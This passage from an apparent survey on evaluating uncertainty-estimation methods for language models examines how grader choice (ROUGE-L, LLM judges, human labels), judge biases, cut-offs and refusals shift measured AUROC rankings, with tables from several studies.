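Santilli and colleagues trained one of their two probes on labels from ROUGE-L recall, with a cut-off of 0.5, and the other on labels from the Qwen2.5-72B judge. Their test graders included the same judge and ROUGE-L recall with a stricter cut-off. The probes' rankings changed a lot between graders, which fits the explanation that the probes had learned a grader's errors. But the rankings of perplexity and negative sequence probability, which use no training labels, also changed, so the changes don't prove that explanation.

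An obvious precaution is to use different judges to label the training and test answers. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, train an encoder that turns answers into vectors, placing correct answers to a question close together and wrong ones further away. Semantic entropy and similar methods can use this encoder instead of an entailment model to compare sampled answers. Qwen2.5-32B labelled the training answers, and Llama-3.1-70B labelled the test answers. The best method with the new encoder reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

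Using distinct judges removes any dependency only if the judges make unrelated mistakes, although Hoche and colleagues write that it does so "by construction". *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested three frontier judges from different providers on preference data, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. If both judges in Hoche and colleagues' study reject correct answers with extra detail, the encoder could learn to separate those answers from short ones and score better on the test labels for doing so. The study did not measure how much a shared judge would have changed its results.

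### One model as judge and uncertainty method

P(True) and stated confidence scores usually come from the model that generated the answers. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model also grades the answers, its grading errors are likely to correlate with its uncertainty scores, which could inflate the method's AUROC. They add that judges make relatively few errors, which limits this effect.

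In the extreme case, the judge ignores the reference and accepts every answer whose P(True) is above 0.5. Every accepted answer then has a lower uncertainty score than every rejected one, and the measured AUROC is 1, even if P(True) is unrelated to correctness. Only the reference answer prevents this, so how closely judges follow it matters.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with false ones. In one version, they drew the replacement at random from answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Thirteen judges then graded two sentences per question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. With the false reference, a judge that always follows it scores 100%, one that rejects everything scores 50%, and one that grades by the original answer scores 0%. The table shows accuracy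 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and PopQA, a set of questions about named entities.

| Judge | SciQ, original | SciQ, replaced | PopQA, original | PopQA, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 97.3 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 99.2 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 98.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 99.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 99.7 | 97.8 |
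| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.3 |

Qwen-2.5-72B, the judge that Santilli and colleagues used, was only 35.1% accurate on SciQ when the references were replaced, so it must have accepted at least 30% of the answers that contradicted the replacements. When Lee and colleagues instead used the judge's own answer as the replacement, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. This suggests that the judges could follow a changed reference but often didn't when it conflicted with what they had learned. More detailed instructions, solved examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not fix this.

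Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem, but their figures are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, whether the replacements were random or plausible. The experiment also used deliberately false references. Most real references are right, so a judge has less reason to override them.

A judge can share mistakes with a generator even when they are different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models against a judge's own answers instead of a reference. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, because the judge and the model often gave the same wrong answer. If a generator repeats such an answer in every sample, its uncertainty score will be low and the judge will mark the answer correct, which makes the uncertainty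 method look better.

### Self-preference in judges

The best-known evidence that judges favour their own answers comes from comparisons in which the judge has no reference answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 11 models compared their own answers with those of seven other models on tasks with checkable solutions. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual multiple-choice questions. Writing out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency.

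Those figures don't show that authorship is the cause, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also prefer a wrong answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one reading-comprehension dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's average preference was 33.5% for its own wrong answers and 7.6 points higher for the replacements. Across the experiments they reproduced, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The control may also remove some real self-preference, because models often share wrong answers and a replacement could repeat the judge's own mistake.

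Wrong labels matter in an evaluation of uncertainty methods whether or not they arise because the judge wrote the answers, but their cause affects the direction of the bias. If the judge is also the generator and accepts wrong answers that it would confidently give itself, those answers will tend to have low uncertainty scores, which raises the measured AUROC. If it accepts wrong answers because it can't tell which answer is right, their scores may be higher than those of other wrong answers, which lowers the AUROC.

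Giving judges a reference answer seems to reduce their self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found that judges with reference answers were less likely to favour their own outputs on free-form questions. They could also correctly grade answers to questions they had failed to answer themselves.

Newer studies find self-preference in ratings of health answers, though these ratings are less like correct-or-wrong labels. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma-4B overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, while the Llama judges showed no strong effect. The bias was smaller on criteria that are easier to verify. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in every judge it tested on medical answers, but the result depended on the measure. One GPT judge had the most negative bias when scoring its own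 answers, yet ranked them above 93.7% of the competing ones. These studies don't measure how self-preference affects the AUROC of an uncertainty method.

### One entailment model for clustering and grading

If an evaluator graded answers with the same entailment model that semantic entropy uses for clustering, any weakness in the model would affect both the grades and the uncertainty scores.

Hoche and colleagues found that a widely used DeBERTa model gave low entailment probabilities to pairs of correct answers that differed in length. For each of 1,000 questions, they paired the shortest correct sample with the longest. The model's entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.29. For pairs of a correct sentence and a bare reference such as "Paris", it was 0.27. Kuhn and colleagues had found entailment classifications reliable, but the answers in their experiment were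 much shorter.

Suppose half the samples for the fado question are "Portugal" and half are "Fado is the national music of Portugal". If the model classifies them as different in meaning, they form two clusters and semantic entropy is 0.69 instead of 0. If the graded answer is the full sentence, the same model will probably mark it wrong against the reference "Portugal". The correct answer then has a high uncertainty score and is labelled incorrect, so the error favours semantic entropy. Both weaknesses have been measured, but their joint effect on AUROC is inferred.

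### Rare words and hedged answers

The other shared bias Santilli and colleagues propose is unusual vocabulary, but they did not test it. If a generator writes "elevation" where the reference answer has "relief", the correct answer may get a high uncertainty score and also be marked wrong.

Santilli and colleagues also suspect that style links judges' grades to stated confidence. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) measured the effect of style on grades by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers that people had labelled correct or wrong, without changing the facts. Five judges graded each version against the reference.

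The first four columns of figures below show how many of GPT-4's answers each judge accepted. The last column, calculated from these, gives the AUROC of a worthless score that only detects hedging, assuming that half the answers are correct, half contain a hedge, and correctness and hedging are unrelated.

| Judge | Correct, neutral | Correct, hedged | Wrong, neutral | Wrong, hedged | AUROC of hedging alone |
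|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 0.49 |

Hedges had almost no effect on people, whose accuracy was 87.3% on neutral answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Confident phrases such as "I am confident that" generally didn't make the judges more lenient than neutral wording, so the evidence suggests that the judges penalize hedging rather than reward confidence.

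If a generator hedges when its stated confidence is low, a judge with this penalty will reject some correct answers that also have high uncertainty scores. The risk is greatest when the evaluator leaves the confidence statement in the text the judge grades. The effect would be small for most judges in the table, but all five are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current judges.

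### Questions with several right answers

A question can have several right answers, and a generator that has learned them all may give a different one each time. *Why Don't You Know?* examines how this affects uncertainty scores, using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks the context needed to answer it. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over five generators, for four of the 16 methods tested. Semantic density measures how close in meaning the sampled answers are to the graded one.

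| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |

When questions have several right answers, semantic density falls from first place to eleventh, stated confidence falls from second to last, and semantic entropy rises from sixth to first. The uncertainty scores of correct answers rise and overlap more with those of wrong answers. Incomplete references did not cause these changes, because the judge accepted any valid answer.

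An incomplete reference would also cause grading errors on questions with several valid answers. If a generator chooses among $k$ valid answers with equal probability, the entropy of its answers is $\log k$. If the reference lists only one of them, the grader rejects a correct answer with probability $1-1/k$. With two valid answers, entropy is 0.69 and the grader rejects half of the correct answers. With ten, entropy is 2.30 and the grader rejects 90%. High uncertainty scores on these questions count against the method when the grader accepts every valid answer, but they improve its result when the grader wrongly rejects many of them. The rise in uncertainty has been measured, but the benefit from incomplete references is derived from this simple model.

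Ambiguous questions tend to have the opposite effect. The generators almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and answered it, and these answers had lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers. *Why Don't You Know?* counts any such answer as wrong and a request for clarification as correct. In an ordinary dataset, the reference might cover only one interpretation, so a confident answer that is right under another would count as wrong and lower the method's score. That label is an error only if the grading criterion allows other interpretations.

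### Faulty references and refusals

References can also be out of date. If a generator's training data contain both the old fact and the new one, its samples may split between them, and the uncertainty score will be high. A grader that uses the old reference rejects the new answer, so the error again favours methods based on sampling. If the reference is instead a simple mistake in the dataset, the generator may give the right answer every time. The grader then rejects an answer with a low uncertainty score, which penalises a good method.

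Lee and colleagues show that a judge may override a faulty reference. When they replaced references at random on FreshQA, whose questions include facts that change over time, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.1%. A judge that overrides references can correct some errors that it would reproduce by following them closely, but it may add its own. The experiment measures how often judges override references, but not how following or overriding them affects the ranking of uncertainty methods.

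Refusals can change an AUROC even if the grader recognises every one. The Llama model that refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions had 18.3% of its answers accepted. On these answers, a score that detects refusals but otherwise carries no information would have an AUROC of 0.64 if refusals count as wrong, 0.23 if they count as correct, and 0.50 if the evaluator leaves them out.

Real methods don't all give refusals high uncertainty scores. A generator that refuses will probably state low confidence in having answered the question. But if it refuses in every sample, the samples can all fall into one cluster, which makes semantic entropy zero. If it refuses in only half of them, semantic entropy is high. Counting refusals as wrong would therefore tend to help stated confidence, but would hurt semantic entropy on questions that the generator always refuses. These effects follow from how the scores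 work, and an evaluator can measure them by computing AUROC with and without the refusals.

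## What happens to rankings when the grader changes

Researchers can measure the combined effect of these biases by regrading the same answers with a different grader. They keep the uncertainty scores fixed and recompute the AUROCs, so any change must come from the labels.

A method's AUROC would change somewhat between graders even if the graders erred at random. According to the shrinkage formula, random errors multiply every method's lead over chance (its AUROC minus 0.5) by the same factor. So if two graders both err at random, the ratio of a method's lead under one grader to its lead under the other should be the same for every method, apart from sampling error. If the ratios differ widely, at least one grader makes errors that are related to the uncertainty scores, and such errors can change the order of the methods.

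### From ROUGE-L to a judge

*The Illusion of Progress* compares six uncertainty methods in this way, using ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and the GPT-4o-mini judge as graders. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD, once without examples in the prompt and once with five. The table gives the AUROCs for two of the 12 resulting sets of answers. The ratio is the lead under the judge divided by the lead under ROUGE-L.

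| Method | Mistral, NQ-Open, no examples: ROUGE-L | Judge | Ratio | Llama, TriviaQA, five examples: ROUGE-L | Judge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.42 | 0.620 | 0.638 | 1.15 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.45 | 0.745 | 0.762 | 1.07 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.24 | 0.800 | 0.826 | 1.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.68 | 0.800 | 0.849 | 1.16 |
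| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.67 | 0.799 | 0.829 | 1.10 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.06 | 0.590 | 0.618 | 1.31 |

On Mistral's answers, semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first and perplexity from third to fifth. The ratios range from 0.06 to 0.68. The standard error of each AUROC is only about 0.015, which is too small to explain this. The change in order is therefore real, and the errors of at least one grader must depend on the scores.

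The results for Llama look much more like random errors. All six AUROCs rise under the judge, and five of the six ratios lie between 1.07 and 1.16. LogDet's ratio falls outside that range, but its lead is so small that a change of 0.01 in one AUROC moves the ratio by about 0.1. The two graders also accept similar shares of Llama's answers, 63.7% and 69.4%, compared with 7.8% and 39.0% of Mistral's.

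Across the 12 sets of answers, eRank comes first in seven under ROUGE-L and in none under the judge. Semantic entropy comes first in ten under the judge, but under ROUGE-L it comes first in only one and ties with perplexity in another. The same paper introduced eRank and says that ROUGE had made it look promising. A researcher who had used only ROUGE-L could have published eRank as the best method.

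The paper's abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That maximum is for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. The divisor also varies within the paper. The average drop for eRank on Llama without examples is 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another, where the divisor is the ROUGE-L score.

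Neither percentage is very meaningful, because a method no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's lead over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%. But the 0.852 may come from using perplexity backwards. If so, the drop is a poor guide to how much ROUGE-L overstates perplexity's performance in normal use.

Without examples in the prompt, 28 of the 36 AUROCs were lower under the judge and eight were higher. For Llama, the AUROC of length-normalised entropy rose by 0.05 to 0.08 on all three datasets, and that of semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on TriviaQA. With five examples, 12 of the 36 AUROCs rose.

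Examples in the prompt also made the changes smaller. The average absolute change in AUROC fell from 0.062 to 0.034 for Llama and from 0.123 to 0.086 for Mistral. The rankings became more stable for Llama, where the average rank correlation between the two graders rose from about 0.6 to 0.8, but less stable for Mistral, where it fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. Examples also brought the methods' scores closer together, so smaller shifts were enough to reorder them.

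*The Illusion of Progress* reports even larger drops in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, but much of that difference arises because PR-AUC depends on the share of answers labelled wrong. If wrong answers are the class to detect, an uninformative score has a PR-AUC equal to that share. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open with no examples in the prompt, the share is 0.92 under ROUGE-L and 0.61 under the judge. Semantic entropy's PR-AUC fell from 0.956 to 0.725, but its lead over an uninformative score grew from about 0.03 to 0.12.

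These results come from a single run with two fairly small generators, and the judge's labels are only a substitute for the truth. The results are strong evidence that the two graders rank methods differently, but weaker evidence that the judge's ranking is correct.

### Picking the most flattering grader

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared more graders, including several versions of ROUGE, BLEU and judges built from different models and prompts. For each pair of graders, they computed the correlation between the two resulting rankings of uncertainty methods. On CoQA and SQuAD, the rankings differed mainly between the judges and the overlap graders, such as ROUGE and BLEU.

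Oddly, the judges' rankings were closer to those from ROUGE-2 and BLEU than to those from other versions of ROUGE, even though the code for ROUGE-2 and BLEU gives very short texts a score of zero. Ielanskyi and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that judges may be the more reliable graders, but agreement with a faulty grader isn't good evidence of reliability. Two faults may partly cancel, since ROUGE-1 favours short answers and ROUGE-2 gives the shortest ones zero.

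They also tested how much a researcher could gain by choosing the grader after seeing the results. For each of 14 scores, including two length baselines, they counted how often it ranked in the top three on the question-answering data. The reference ranking averages results from several judges. They then picked the grader and settings that made each score look best.

| Score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most flattering grader |
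|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| G-NLL | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Minimum token probability scores an answer by its least probable token, and G-NLL is the negative log-probability of the answer formed by always choosing the most probable next token. The four scores that gain most, at the top of the table, use only one answer's token probabilities or its length. TokenSAR, which weights each token by its importance to the meaning, is the only one of the 14 scores that gains nothing.

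The test measures how much abuse is possible, not how much occurs. Choosing the most favorable of many graders will usually raise a score's rank even if the graders differ only by chance. The number of evaluations is also small. The percentages in the reference column are consistent with a total of 16, so 12.5% would be two evaluations.

With the averaged judges, length-normalised semantic entropy reaches the top three on the question-answering data far more often than the plain version. This conflicts with Ielanskyi and colleagues' own conclusion that dividing by length is harmful in nearly every setting except the detection of scrambled inputs.

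### Human labels as the standard

When two graders disagree about the best method, only better labels can settle which grader is right. Ilia and Aziz therefore ranked the methods using human labels they collected. They took 100 questions from TriviaQA, and 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous factual questions from AmbigQA. Four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B) answered all 300 questions, which gives 12 combinations of model and question set with 100 answers each.

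One of the researchers labelled every answer. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer, and extra claims mattered only if they were nonsensical. Refusals counted as wrong. The other researcher relabelled two of the 12 sets, and the agreement between their labels (κ) was 0.88 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on the ambiguous questions.

They compared seven uncertainty methods: sequence probability, its length-normalised version, entropy over sampled answers, semantic entropy, P(True), stated confidence and semantic confidence. Semantic confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that don't contradict the graded answer.

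The automatic graders included exact match, several overlap and embedding measures with various cut-offs, and two language-model judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Ilia and Aziz grouped the graders by their F1 against the human labels, calling a grader good if its F1 was above 0.7, medium between 0.3 and 0.7, and bad below 0.3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the grader accepts).

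The table averages their results over the 12 combinations, or over 11 for the medium graders, because one combination had no medium graders. Positions run from 1 (best) to 7 (worst).

| Method's true position | Position under good graders | Medium | Bad | Change in AUROC under good graders | Medium | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 | −0.04 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
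| 7 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.12 |

With good graders, the best method usually stays near the top. With bad graders, the best, middle and worst methods all rank about fourth on average, as they would in a random order. The best method fell furthest with Llama-3.1-8B on the ambiguous questions. P(True) had the highest AUROC there, at 0.79, but bad graders ranked it 6.4th on average.

Ilia and Aziz describe the heavier loss for the best methods as a previously unidentified effect. Part of it follows from the shrinkage formula, since a method with a larger lead over chance has more to lose, and the worst method has almost no lead. Under good graders, the averages fit the formula fairly well. The best method loses 14% of its lead and the fourth-placed method loses 15%, as if the grading errors were random.

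That explanation fails for the other graders. Medium graders reduce the best method's lead by 33% and the fourth's by 13%. Under medium and bad graders, the worst method's AUROC also rises, whereas random errors should pull it towards 0.5. On TriviaQA answers from Qwen2.5-7B, for example, entropy was the worst method, with an AUROC of 0.67, but it averaged 0.96 under the bad graders.

The kind of method seems to matter too. In three of the 12 combinations, the best method was sequence probability or its normalised version, and bad graders ranked it 1.6 on average. In the other nine, the best method was stated confidence, P(True) or semantic confidence, and bad graders ranked it 5.3 on average. The bad graders in this study include exact match and strict BLEU, which accept little besides the bare reference answer. A generator often gives such an answer a high probability, so these graders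 probably keep sequence probability near the top regardless of how well it measures uncertainty.

The AUROCs under bad graders are very uncertain. A grader that never accepts a wrong answer has an F1 below 0.3 only if it rejects more than 82% of the correct ones. If 60 of the 100 answers are correct, such a grader labels at most ten of them correct, and the AUROC depends on where those few fall in the uncertainty ranking. This may partly explain entropy's AUROC of 0.96.

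Another limitation is that the "truly best" method is the one that scored highest on the same 100 human-labelled answers. Some of these winners were probably lucky, and that advantage would tend to disappear with different labels, so a little of the fall from first place would occur even with an unbiased grader. Ilia and Aziz checked stability by drawing 20 questions ten times and found similar patterns, but samples of 20 are too small to rank close competitors reliably. The second annotator's labels also led to similar results.

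The effect also appears with metrics other than AUROC. On the TriviaQA answers, automatic labels again tended to hurt the better methods more, both in how many answers a system could give at an error rate of 20% and in its error rate if it gave 80% of its answers.

### Why F1 predicts the damage only coarsely

Better graders distort rankings less on average, but a high F1 doesn't guarantee a faithful ranking. Ilia and Aziz compared each grader's order of the seven methods with the human order, using a similarity measure that weights the top places more. Graders with almost the same F1 differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human order, even among those with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9. Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of methods that two rankings put in the same order, gave similar results.

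One reason is that F1 depends on the generator's accuracy. If a generator is right 80% of the time, a grader that accepts every answer has an F1 of 0.89. Its labels can't be used to compare uncertainty methods, because AUROC is undefined when no answer is labelled wrong. By the study's definition, this grader would still count as good for any generator that is more than 54% accurate.

The other reason is that F1 does not reflect which answers the grader gets wrong. Ilia and Aziz divided the grader's errors into correct answers that it rejects and wrong answers that it accepts. They then converted all uncertainty scores to a common confidence scale and looked at where each type of error fell on it.

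Suppose a grader rejects a correct answer. AUROC now compares this answer with every answer labelled correct, and the effect depends on its confidence:

- If its confidence is lower than that of an accepted correct answer, the method gets credit for a pair that shouldn't count, since both answers are correct.
- If its confidence is lower than that of an accepted wrong answer, the method gets credit for a pair that it ordered wrongly.
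- Pairs with rejected wrong answers drop out, so the method loses credit for those it ordered properly and escapes a penalty for those it didn't.

When the grader wrongly rejects an answer, a method that gave the answer low confidence tends to look better than it is, and one that gave it high confidence tends to look worse. Wrongly accepting an answer tends to have the opposite effect.

On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the three best graders were ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.1 and the two judges. They had similar F1 values but made different errors. ROUGE-L seemed to penalise stated confidence more than the judges did, while GPT-5.4-mini seemed to penalise sequence probability more than ROUGE-L did. For semantic entropy, ROUGE-L's errors in the two directions roughly cancelled out. The same grader can therefore barely affect the measured performance of one method but distort that of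 another.

This analysis explains the mechanism well, but its specific findings are tentative because they rest on visual inspection of plots for 100 answers. If about 70 of those answers are correct, a grader with an F1 of 0.9 makes only about 15 errors, and the findings could change if a few of those errors fell on different answers.

### Moving the cut-off

When a grader gives a continuous score, each cut-off for correctness produces a different set of labels, so changing the cut-off can have the same effect as changing the grader. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this makes rankings of uncertainty methods unstable. Their evidence is a plot adapted from earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which the order of the methods changes as the cut-off varies.

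The length limit derived earlier may explain why rankings change with the ROUGE-L cut-off. With a one-word reference, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the longest answer that can be marked correct from 18 words to two. An uncertainty score that rises with length should therefore move up the ranking, even if it detects wrong answers no better than before.

Ilia and Aziz's results also suggest that the cut-off matters. On TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L was among the three best graders with a cut-off of 0.1 but only middling at the usual 0.3. Valjakka and colleagues found that even lower cut-offs worked best.

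Cut-offs matter less when most answers are only a few words long and the methods are closely related, as in the TriviaQA check by Kuhn and colleagues. A change of labels can affect unrelated methods more unevenly. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer questions from QASC, a set of science questions, and picked the 10% of samples with the highest uncertainty under each method. Only 8% of the samples picked under semantic entropy or P(True) were picked under both, compared with about 5% for two random choices. With so little overlap, the two methods are likely to rank any group of mislabelled answers quite differently.

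### Replacing one judge with another

Most of the large changes described so far involve an overlap grader. The evidence on replacing one judge with another is more reassuring. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty methods on answers from Mistral-7B and two Llama 2 models. The tasks included short questions, long articles and questions about things that don't exist, and Llama-3.1-70B judged the answers. When the researchers regraded the answers with a second judge, the two rankings of the methods had a rank correlation of 0.906 to 0.995 in nine comparisons, although the two judges' labels could differ widely.

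This fits the shrinkage formula, under which even many errors leave the order intact if they are unrelated to the scores. But a high correlation is easier to reach with 46 methods than with six. Agnimo and colleagues report that some of the strong methods ranked answers in nearly the same way and that several weak ones were consistently near the bottom. Weak methods that stay there raise the correlation even if the top places change. If the figures are Spearman correlations, a value of 0.906 still allows a typical method to move by about six places.

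The choice of task and generator made a larger difference in that study. With the judge held fixed, the order of the methods varied substantially between tasks and between models.

To measure how much an AUROC varies with the choice of judge, Ielanskyi and colleagues graded each answer up to 14 times with different models, prompts and random draws. The standard deviation of a method's AUROC under a single judge reached 0.04 in some cases, about as large as many published differences between methods. That figure probably overstates the risk to rankings, because a judge that lowers every method's AUROC equally leaves their order unchanged.

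*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found larger differences between judges in a related problem, the ranking of AI systems. The study had five judges compare the outputs of nine systems in about 4,000 pairings, then checked the resulting rankings against human votes. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.167 to 0.889, with a median of 0.667. Two low-cost judges matched the human votes better than two larger models from Anthropic did.

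The study also included a simulation in which each judge disagreed with people as often as it really did, but at random. Every judge's actual τ fell within the simulated range. With nine systems, τ can't show whether a judge has a systematic preference or disagrees with people at random. The problem is worse in the regrading studies, which compare six or seven methods. With six, reversing one pair changes τ by 0.13. The ratios of leads are more informative because they use the size of each change as well as the order.

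### Findings that recur and findings that don't

Every study that compared overlap graders with judges found that the two rank uncertainty methods differently. Santilli and colleagues, Ielanskyi and colleagues and *The Illusion of Progress* used different generators and mostly different methods, so the result is unlikely to come from the setup of one experiment. Ilia and Aziz add that graders that agree closely with human labels usually still rank the best method near the top.

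The studies also largely agree on which scores gain from poor grading. Length baselines do much better under ROUGE-L in *The Illusion of Progress* and under the most favourable grader in the test by Ielanskyi and colleagues. In the same test, scores based on a single answer's token probabilities also rank much higher under poor grading. In Ilia and Aziz's results, bad graders raise the AUROC of sequence probability or its normalised version in eight of the nine cases where that method truly ranks first or fourth.

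Studies disagree on whether weak graders make uncertainty methods look better overall. *The Illusion of Progress* concludes that overlap measures systematically overestimate performance. Ilia and Aziz find that weaker graders underestimate the best methods and overestimate the worst. Differences in which methods each study tested may explain much of the disagreement. The methods that Ilia and Aziz found were underestimated were mainly P(True), stated confidence and semantic confidence, none of which *The Illusion of Progress* tested.

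The best method also differs from study to study. Semantic entropy wins 10 of 12 comparisons under the judge in *The Illusion of Progress*, but none of 12 under the human labels of Ilia and Aziz. There, stated confidence, P(True) and semantic confidence win three each, and the two versions of sequence probability win the other three between them. Better grading can remove a false winner such as eRank, but it hasn't produced a consistent winner across generators and datasets.

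No regrading study seems to cover frontier generators or answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, though one may exist. The largest generator in the studies described here is Llama-3 70B, used by Ielanskyi and colleagues, and most of the generators have 13 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-5.4-mini appears only as a grader.

The results may not carry over to newer models. A frontier model answers most questions in these datasets correctly, and random label errors reduce AUROC more when accuracy is that high. But newer judges may make fewer errors, and generators that follow instructions better may keep to a short format that is easy to grade. The closest work in the survey by Ilia and Aziz is a 2026 benchmark of confidence estimators for large reasoning models by Khanmohammadi and colleagues. It grades answers by string matching and with GPT-5-nano, and the survey lists no human validation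 for it.

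## Tasks whose answers can be checked exactly

When graders disagree, an evaluator can look for a better grader or for a task that doesn't need one. A program can check a multiple-choice option, the output of code or the number of words in a sentence without interpreting any text. The resulting correctness labels don't depend on phrasing, so a long correct answer is as likely to be labeled correctly as a short one. But changing the task can also change which uncertainty methods work well, even when every label is right.

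### Multiple-choice options in free-form prompts

*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin et al., 2025) keeps the free-form question but takes the answers from a multiple-choice dataset. For example, a question in QASC is "Climate is generally described in terms of what?", and its eight options include "sand" and "local weather conditions". MCQA-Eval builds a separate prompt for each option, instead of showing the generator all eight as an ordinary multiple-choice test would. Each prompt contains an instruction to answer with a short phrase, then the question, and ends with one option, such as "Answer: sand", as if the generator had written "sand" itself. The dataset's answer key then labels one of the eight answers correct and the other seven wrong.

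Methods based on token probabilities need little change. The generator processes the finished prompt, and a program reads the probability that the generator assigns to each token of "sand". For methods based on sampling, the generator gets only the question and writes 20 answers. The method measures how similar these answers are to each other, adds "sand" as a 21st answer and computes how close it is to the others. It then replaces "sand" with the next option and reuses the same 20 samples. The samples don't count towards AUROC because nobody has checked whether they are correct.

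Liu and colleagues tested 12 confidence estimators on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They used 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, 926 from QASC, and 1,000 each from MedQA (medical board exams) and the two parts of RACE (English exams for Chinese pupils). The table gives the AUROCs of four estimators for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Estimator | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MedQA | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school |
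|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Sequence probability | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Distance from the centre of the samples, by entailment | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Average word overlap with the samples | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

P(True) is the best of all 12 estimators on the first three datasets and the worst on both parts of RACE. According to the paper, it does very well on every generator except Llama 2. This is true for CommonsenseQA but not for Qwen on RACE. For all four generators, the entailment-based distance is the best of the six sampling-based estimators on CommonsenseQA and QASC, but the worst of them on MedQA. Every label comes from an answer key, so a grader can't have caused these reversals.

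Some of the differences on MedQA are too small to mean much. With Llama 2, all 12 estimators have AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.56. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing datasets that suit the generator's ability, since the methods score nearly the same on a dataset that is too hard.

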